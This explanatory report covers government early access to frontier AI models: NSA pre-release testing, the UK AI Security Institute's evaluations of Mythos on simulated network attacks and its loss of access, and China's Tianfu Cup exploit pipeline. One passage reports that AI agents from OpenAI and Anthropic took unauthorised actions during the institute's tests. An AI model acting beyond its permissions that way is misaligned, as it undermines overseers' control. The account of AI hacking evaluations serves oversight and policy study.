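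The government also helps the developer choose the trusted partners. A bank that gets a covered model a month early can repair its systems a month before its competitors. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that the order could create a tiered system in which some companies get the best models first. The White House had already rejected Anthropic's plan that spring to give its Mythos model to about 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials had security concerns and also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The NSA was already using Mythos, so the government had its own interest in how Anthropic shared out that capacity.

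Developers are supposed to get "appropriate" protections in return for access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order does not define any of them. "Use" matters most for an agency like the NSA, because a rule on use would determine whether the agency may use a developer's model for anything besides testing.

Under the last part of section 3, nothing "in this section" authorises officials to require a licence or prior approval for a new model. This does not affect any powers they have under other laws, such as those on exports, so it is narrower than the explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing that Defense One described. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who felt pressured to take part could not sue under it.

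### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official replied that the White House didn't have to make the framework public just because it was unclassified.

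Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about briefings at the White House on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It restricts which employees can use a model during the 30 days, and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing these models makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves less time to fix problems.

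The logs are a sensible precaution because they would at least let an investigator see who had used a model if somebody bet on its release date or sold its score to an investor. But the programme also gathers sensitive material in one place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that federal systems holding model details and information on cyber threats could become a target, and that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

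Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that open-weight models are exempt for now, though officials told companies they might include them later. The exemption covers even models as good at hacking as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The NSA can still test such a model, but only after its public release.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the companies most likely to fall under the framework, helped to shape it by commenting on a draft. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August briefings. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a letter in which more than 25 organisations on the left and right asked the White House to publish the text, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that firms that had not been briefed might not volunteer for a review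 they knew so little about.

### A hazard to assess and a tool to use

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Suppose a model under test finds one in a brand of router used by both American hospitals and a foreign army. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, both the hospitals and the army get a fix. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to spy on the army, but the hospitals remain exposed to anyone else who finds it.

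The NSA has faced this choice for decades, and the government has a separate process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws. Models like Mythos can find thousands of them, so the choice comes up far more often. These models probably also make it less valuable to keep a flaw secret, because a rival's model may find it a few months later. The order favours repair by setting up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury in consultation with the NSA and others, to check newly found flaws and coordinate the fixes. This role lets the NSA see many flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

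Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA therefore has competing duties to judge whether a new model is dangerous and to get the best models to its own staff.

At a conference in August 2026, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said of the second task, "We want access to all the models." Defense One reported his remarks and also summarised New York Times reporting, in which current and former officials said the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. They said the agency was also assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

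The NSA also uses AI models as a customer, which is easily mistaken for pre-release testing. In April 2026, before the order existed, it was one of about 40 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It had this access even though the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". When Kosiba spoke of "access", he could have meant using a model through a company's service, running a copy on government computers or testing classified networks with it. He didn't say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

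There is good evidence that the NSA has considered using Mythos against foreign networks, but no public evidence that it has used a model lent under the order in this way. It is not known whether the framework would allow it. A cautious developer might assume that whatever the NSA learns in a test will reach the people who break into networks, even if the model itself does not, because analysts who have spent 30 days finding out what a model is best at are unlikely to forget it.

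### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

In June 2026 the administration placed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security, and the company withdrew its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some NSA analysts then learned they would lose Mythos 5 too, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One of the article's sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. An official reportedly said that the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost access because their permission came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

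The NSA has no publicly known frontier model of its own, so it depends on companies that can withdraw theirs. In this case, the company was responding to a decision by the US government.

In the same weeks, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. Both accounts are second-hand, and outsiders had no report to check them against because the results were classified.

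### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Later that month, the government used what it knew about an unreleased model to influence the launch. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that handles science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

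OpenAI had been working with the administration for some time, and officials had been able to preview GPT-5.6's abilities. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but that he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July.

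The order did not require OpenAI to agree, and the framework did not exist yet. But a directive from Lutnick's department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, and OpenAI could reasonably have wondered what would happen if it refused. OpenAI's willingness to show the model early made such a specific request possible. The delay was short, though, and defenders got some time with a powerful hacking model before criminals did.

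Axios did not name the NSA among those who made the request, and the deadline for the classified benchmark was still weeks away. The episode is evidence of how the administration used early knowledge, but not of how the NSA's tests work.

### The encryption findings

The NSA's part is clearer in a second case, which began with research inside the laboratories. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. This stayed secret for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

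The government then asked the companies to pause. According to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google almost stopped its cryptography research in November. OpenAI paused as well. VandeHei wrote that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

On 2 December the NSA and several technology companies warned publicly that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than previously believed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards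 designed to withstand quantum computers.

For several months, a small number of people in government and at three companies knew something that would have interested banks, foreign governments and owners of bitcoin. Someone who knew in September could have bet against bitcoin, although no report suggests that anyone did. The NSA, which intercepts encrypted messages, stood to gain in a different way, because early news of a weakness helps it decide which messages to keep and which methods of attack to try.

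The agency's known uses of the knowledge were mostly defensive. VandeHei reported that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected and followed it with specific guidance. If everyone follows that advice, the NSA's own eavesdropping will probably become harder. A warning in the summer, before anyone understood the problem well, might have caused more panic than repair. The NSA could also have exploited the findings in the meantime, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

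The NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant AI-backed code-breaking result and require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Altman has said that "who sees what when" in this field is for the government to decide, because its interest is so strong.

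Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters's sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put China's models only 90 days behind. Every lag that CAISI or its British counterpart measured was longer, but a few such pauses would erase even a 180-day lead. Requiring clearances could also prevent some of the many foreign experts at American laboratories from reading their own work if the government classified it.

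### Models "rejected or pulled back"

VandeHei also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He said the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, which he compared to a secret regulatory regime. His account is hard to reconcile with an order that lets developers choose whether to hand over a model and creates no licensing requirement.

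He named no models, however, and the interventions already on record could account for much of what he described:

| Intervention in 2026 | Who acted | Form it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to Mythos, spring | White House | Rejection of Anthropic's plan | Anthropic later expanded access to about 150 organisations |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Commerce Department | Export controls | Anthropic withdrew both; the administration later lifted the limits |
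| GPT-5.6, June | Two White House offices | Request | Limited release first, public release in July |
| Cryptography research, autumn | NSA | Request | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused the work |

None of these used the order's framework, and only the export controls were clearly compulsory. The order's wording on licensing did not prevent any of them, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

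If VandeHei means other models that the NSA examined and the public never heard of, the voluntary programme has become something close to a licensing system. He has access to officials and executives, so this is possible, but a single article without names or dates can't establish it. A developer might also change its plans after a bad test result without being ordered to, and an official could describe that as a rejection.

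### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. No outsider has the access to catch a mistake, and mistakes would not become public. If the benchmark overstated a model's hacking ability, its developer could face a month of unnecessary scrutiny, and if it understated the ability, a dangerous model might miss review.

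The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would judge. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do now when they approve cloud services after an outside assessment. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, so that a company could tell whether it qualified.

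An assessor of this kind would be well placed to find technical errors. It would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the Defense Department would designate the centres and already has contracts with them. A centre that regularly contradicted its sponsor might worry about losing its next contract, just as a private evaluator worries about losing its next chance to test a model. The extra step would also use some of the 30 days.

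There are strong reasons to hide the test questions, but much weaker ones to hide who may use a borrowed model, how long officials keep it or how they choose the partners. If the benchmark includes flaws that nobody has fixed, publishing it would show attackers ways to break in. Even without such flaws, a developer who knew the questions and the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could see which abilities worry the NSA most. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

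Another argument for the NSA is its expertise. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the top models and to handle an encryption crisis. That is probably close to the truth for encryption, since much of the world's most advanced code-breaking happens at the NSA's headquarters. But it overstates the NSA's role in ordinary hacking tests, because CAISI has measured the attack skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Britain's institute does similar work in public.

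The administration also helped cause the shortage of civilian expertise. It had spent a year cutting back CISA, which still lacked access to Mythos in April while the NSA was using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Even a technically skilled civilian agency is a poor check on the NSA if it has less money and independence.

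### What records requests have revealed

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, used the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August to ask four agencies for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. It sued on 1 September, arguing in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", partly because two leading AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors in those companies would want to know how the government might delay the next model.

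The first release came within two weeks and had 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in it except, unsurprisingly, that the White House's science adviser and its chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

On 30 October the government sent an index of 30 further records but withheld all 60 pages of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists, among other records, a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft of the executive order from 24 May. Public knowledge of the framework's terms still comes from press reports of the August briefings.

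The government withheld the framework under three exemptions in the Act, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged or internal deliberations. In August, the official who talked to Axios had spoken as if the framework were unclassified. Either parts of it were classified all along, or someone classified them later. The exemption for deliberations also seems ill-suited to a document that the White House had called complete. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, had told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". The court may still order the government to release some of the framework, including the terms on what the NSA may do with a model it has borrowed.

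## The UK AI Security Institute: access that depends on others

Most of the models that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to test belong to American companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House can back up its requests to these companies with export controls and government contracts. The British government has had to rely on goodwill. This gave its testers early access to the best models for almost three years, but they lost that access for part of autumn 2026.

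### Access by agreement

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded the institute in November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its purpose was to keep progress in AI from catching Britain and the world off guard.

*Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary and had worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DSIT (2026), the institute's parent department for science and technology, counted more than 30 models by the end of March 2026 and reported access agreements with the major developers. The institute also tests models that are already public, so neither figure shows how many were unreleased.

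The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to government computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It says the companies give it privileged access to their development methods, but its public description doesn't specify how long it gets a model for or who decides what it may publish.

The developers get free expert criticism in return. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had fixed many weaknesses the institute found before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers don't get official approval, since the institute never endorses a model as safe. Ilott and Leung added that it can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

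The government has never given the institute the power to demand access to a model. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung expected a law that would give it more power and independence. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, and the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute still had no legal power to compel access.

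### Testing Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The institute had early access and tested the model on "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute also tested it on short puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

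The model failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck on the office computers and never reached that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack a power station.

Both simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had given it initial access. AISI's warning therefore covered only weakly defended systems. This caution fits an objection that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes to sceptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. A model can be very good at attacking undefended networks and still cause no catastrophe if the important ones are defended.

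The institute then received a newer version of the same model. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, dates that report to mid-May. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap that large in favour of the newer one more than one time in ten. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, so the newer version probably was better. Early access often means access to an early version, and here the April results seem to have understated what the model could do a month later.

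The same post shows that the institute can be months ahead of the public. The institute tracks a time horizon like METR's, but only for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, which it did not publish until May. Over a year, the horizon would grow nearly threefold at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one.

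By then the test was becoming too easy to measure further progress. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. The institute had also capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable with older ones. The institute later warned that tests with such low token limits can understate the danger, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

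### Who used the results

Narayan made the main finding public in April. In remarks reported in City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, he said "We've taken action based on our findings" but did not say what the action was.

On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, two other ministers wrote to business leaders. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) used the institute's finding to urge companies to discuss hacking at board level, get a government-backed security certificate and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They acknowledged that experts recommend the same precautions against ordinary hackers. The early knowledge made the advice more urgent but didn't change it much.

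The ministers also overstated the institute's estimates. They told businesses that the institute believed "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, down from eight. The institute's published estimates covered only the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, and its February figure was 4.7 months. Doubling every four months gives an eightfold increase in a year, compared with about sixfold at 4.7 months. The ministers may have seen a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview, but a month later the institute was still unsure whether the recent jump was a new trend.

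The wording of the finding changed again when it reached the companies that run essential services. The ministers had called Mythos "substantially more capable" at attack than any model the institute had assessed. A week later, Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators that Mythos was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting weaknesses. Both were describing the same test, and an operator who read only Ofcom's letter might have worried much less.

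Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that a group convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April to discuss Mythos and concluded that the finance industry was "prepared". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank and the Treasury later warned in a joint statement, however, that firms which had neglected basic security would become steadily more exposed, and told them to prepare to fix flaws faster and in larger numbers.

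The institute also passes its findings to other government departments and works with the NCSC. The NCSC defends British networks, but it is part of GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications much as the NSA does for the United States. Adam Beaumont, who served as the institute's interim director, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. So Britain also faces the question of whether an intelligence agency will treat a model as a hazard or a tool, although there is no public evidence that GCHQ has used the institute's early access for spying.

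### The dispute over who tests first

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the directive, which suspended access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The wording had no exception for testers working for an allied government.

The administration later lifted those controls, but on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this had never happened with a major model before, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration.

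The government avoided criticising Anthropic publicly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said the institute was still working with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. At that point, withholding the model could have been an isolated decision by one company.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The companies had launched three more models two days before Politico's story, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked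 the launches to the request.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did the institute test it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear; the White House had reportedly asked the companies to wait |

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners, and the developers were American. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is true of GPT-6 Astra only if American agencies had finished testing it before the British began.

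Anthropic never explained its decision. In its launch announcement, the company said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. So Anthropic was probably following the government's wishes, and may not have singled out the institute.

It is reasonable for a country to want to repair its own systems first when a model can find thousands of flaws. British testers were unlikely to attack American networks, but each additional group that holds a model is another place someone could steal it from, and the US government may also have considered what GCHQ would learn. However, British hospitals and banks run much of the same software. Waiting does them little harm as long as nobody else can use the model, but it puts them in danger if the developer releases the model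 before British testers have had their turn.

How much the institute loses by going second therefore depends on how soon the developer launches after the American review, which can last up to 30 days for a covered model. If the company launches the day after the review ends, the institute gets no time with the model before release, but a two-week wait would still give it longer than many outside evaluators get.

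### Has access resumed?

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request. The Straits Times repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and neither the White House nor the companies had responded to it. The next day Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reported that he told Bloomberg he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. But he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome was.

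Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that access "was restored" after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted longer, because at least one model had gone only to American testers by 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story.

The permission has been restored, but it is harder to establish whether the institute is receiving models early again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri didn't name any model that the institute had tested early since October, and neither did Narayan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still offering developers the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The tests may well have restarted without an announcement, since the institute doesn't publish everything it does.

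### Would a legal power help?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 decision by saying that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory.

A British law could help the institute get access from a reluctant company, especially if the penalty were losing the right to sell in Britain. It would help much less if the company's own government opposed that access. Under the June directive, an American developer that obeyed a British order to hand over Mythos 5 would have broken American rules. The developer would presumably have disobeyed the British order, because Britain is the smaller market.

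The European Union's AI Office has a legal right to demand access to general-purpose models, but RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to grant it because the office is a regulator. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and still didn't have Mythos 5.1. Companies may have been so open with the British institute partly because it has no power over them and cannot fine them for the weaknesses they reveal.

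Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, drew a harsher conclusion, calling any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". He thinks the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. He may be right, but the October reversal suggests that the administration also saw some value in British testing, or at least little to gain from a quarrel. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that the institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so withholding models from it also deprives American developers of some of the best criticism available.

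### Does dependence discourage criticism?

Like any tester that wants access to the next model, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The British government has other reasons to do the same. According to City AM, officials were hoping to persuade Anthropic to expand in Britain in April, while the institute was publishing on Mythos Preview.

The institute has nevertheless published some pointed criticism. In August 2026 it named OpenAI and Anthropic, its two most important sources of unreleased models, when it reported that their agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests.

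Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute a few weeks later. The White House's request explains this better than retaliation for the criticism does, as OpenAI had received the same criticism and still handed over GPT-6 Astra. When the institute lost access, its director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged it.

The institute was also blunt after the dispute. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed how uncertain they were. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems.

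This letter is weaker evidence of independence than the August report. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passages that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee. They criticise no company by name, and some laboratory leaders had told Burnham that they were worried too. The institute loses little goodwill by giving a general warning about AI, but it would lose much more if it reported, a week before a launch, that a particular company's next model was unsafe. Outsiders can't know whether the institute has ever softened or shelved such a report.

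The institute also has an incentive to emphasise danger, because an organisation that measures danger tends to grow when governments are afraid. Burnham used its letter to argue for independent checks on developers, and the latest Budget had committed another £500 million to a group of projects that includes testing frontier models. The letter's warning may be entirely sound, but a reader should weigh this incentive along with the institute's need to keep developers happy.

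### Staff from the laboratories

The institute recruits many of its senior staff from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

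This experience makes the tests better, because someone who has built these models knows how to get the best performance out of them and which of a company's assurances to question. But the worry about ties to a former employer, which came up over CAISI's director in April, applies to several senior posts in Britain.

Testers can also leave the institute to work for a laboratory. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than the private sector. Some of its testers therefore probably expect to join a laboratory one day and would rather not antagonise a future employer. They would be valuable recruits, because they have seen several rivals' models before release. A confidentiality agreement can stop a former tester from handing over scores, but it can't easily stop them from steering a new employer away from an approach they watched fail at a competitor.

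Civil service rules require officials to declare relevant interests, and departments can put conditions on the jobs officials take after leaving. The institute's public descriptions of its staff include nothing like Apollo Research's published rule on financial interests. They list the leaders' former employers but don't show whether anyone still owns shares in one or is barred from testing its models.

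## Two state-backed hacking contests: China's Tianfu Cup and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A government that doesn't want to depend on AI developers for early knowledge can offer prizes for it. The organiser of a hacking contest learns about new software flaws before the public does, and finds out who is good at discovering them. China's Tianfu Cup and the American AI Cyber Challenge both produced this knowledge, but their rules for sharing it were nearly opposite. The Tianfu Cup grew out of a policy of keeping knowledge of flaws inside China. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge and required the finalists to publish their code.

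### Why Chinese hackers stopped competing abroad

Pwn2Own, an international contest, pays hackers who break into products such as Chrome, Windows and the iPhone using zero-day flaws. The organisers then report the flaws to the manufacturers, who can fix them. Until 2017 Chinese hackers won a large share of the prizes, according to The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy*.

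Zhou Hongyi, founder and chief executive of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, thought this was a waste. In remarks quoted by Threatpost, he complained that flaws could "no longer be used" once they became public, and said that researchers and their knowledge should "stay in China" to preserve the flaws' "strategic value". An attack on the iPhone, for example, loses most of its value for spying once Apple learns how it works.

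Beijing then banned Chinese citizens from entering hacking contests overseas, and the Tianfu Cup started in 2018 as a domestic replacement. It offered similar prizes for breaking into much the same foreign products, but its entrants reportedly had to give their findings to the government instead of the manufacturers.

### The iPhone exploit of 2018

The first Tianfu Cup took place in November 2018, with more than $1 million in prizes. Qixun Zhao, a researcher at Qihoo 360, won the top prize of $200,000 for an attack he called "Chaos". It began in Apple's Safari browser and used a chain of flaws to take control of even the newest iPhones.

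Apple fixed the problem about two months later, but somebody had already used the attack. In August 2019 Google described a campaign that used hacked websites to infect visitors' iPhones through five different chains of flaws. Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits To Wield* reports that one of the chains was Zhao's, and that Google said an unnamed attacker had also discovered it. Schneier on Security's *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs* dates the Apple update that fixed the flaws the websites exploited to 7 February 2019, nearly three months after the contest. The attackers may therefore have had other working methods for a few weeks after Apple fixed Zhao's.

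Press reports identified the victims as Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Some accounts call the campaign targeted, and others say it hit anyone who visited the sites. Both can be true if the attackers chose sites that mainly Uyghurs read.

In 2021 US officials went further. MIT Technology Review's *How China turned a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs* (2021) reported their claim that the attack came out of the Tianfu Cup. The evidence gets weaker with each step from the contest to an intelligence service:

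| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Zhao demonstrated the attack in November 2018 | Public result of the contest |
| Someone used the same attack before Apple's fix | Findings by Google and Apple |
| The victims were mainly Uyghurs | Press reports and US officials |
| The attackers worked for the Chinese state | Statements by US officials |
| They got the attack through the contest | Statements by US officials, the timing and China's policy on flaws |

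No public document shows that Zhao, his employer or the organisers passed the code to anyone. Zhao denied any involvement and told MIT Technology Review that he couldn't remember who had received the code after his win. He also suggested that the attackers had probably used it after Apple's fix. Google's and Apple's findings contradict him on the timing, which makes his account less convincing but doesn't show who passed the code on.

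The attackers could also have found the flaws themselves. No one has linked their other four chains to the Tianfu Cup, so they could evidently find or buy iPhone attacks without it. But a transfer seems more likely than a coincidence, because the attack appeared on the websites within about two months of the contest, and the Chinese government had just stopped the country's hackers from taking such discoveries abroad.

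### The 48-hour rule

In 2021 China extended the state's early access to information about flaws well beyond contests. Its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since that September, require manufacturers, but not the people who find flaws, to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of a flaw in their own product. The regulations also forbid researchers to give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the manufacturer. A Chinese hacker can therefore tell Apple about a flaw in the iPhone but can't take it to Pwn2Own, because another foreign company runs that contest.

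Manufacturers can rarely fix a serious flaw in two days. If the rule had applied to Zhao's discovery and Apple had reported it on time, the ministry would have known about a way into every iPhone for nearly two months before the fix. It could use such a warning innocently, to protect government networks or press a slow manufacturer to hurry. The US National Security Agency would also like to hear about new flaws early, but American manufacturers have no general duty to report every flaw they find to the agency.

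The rule also makes the Tianfu Cup less important as a source of flaws, because the ministry should now learn of flaws in products sold in China anyway. A contest can still supply things that a manufacturer's report usually lacks, such as a working attack and an introduction to the person who wrote it.

### The Tianfu Cup's return in 2026

The contest grew and then became more secretive. In 2021 entrants won $1.9 million for attacks on Windows, the iPhone's operating system, Chrome and other products, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. The 2023 contest focused on Chinese products such as Huawei's. The organisers held no contest in 2024 or 2025.

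The Tianfu Cup returned on 29 and 30 January 2026. Natto Thoughts, a research group that studies Chinese hacking, found that the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, now organises it. VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reports that the contest's website blocked visitors from outside China and went offline after the event. The targets included the iPhone 17, Windows 11 and Chrome, but no results became public.

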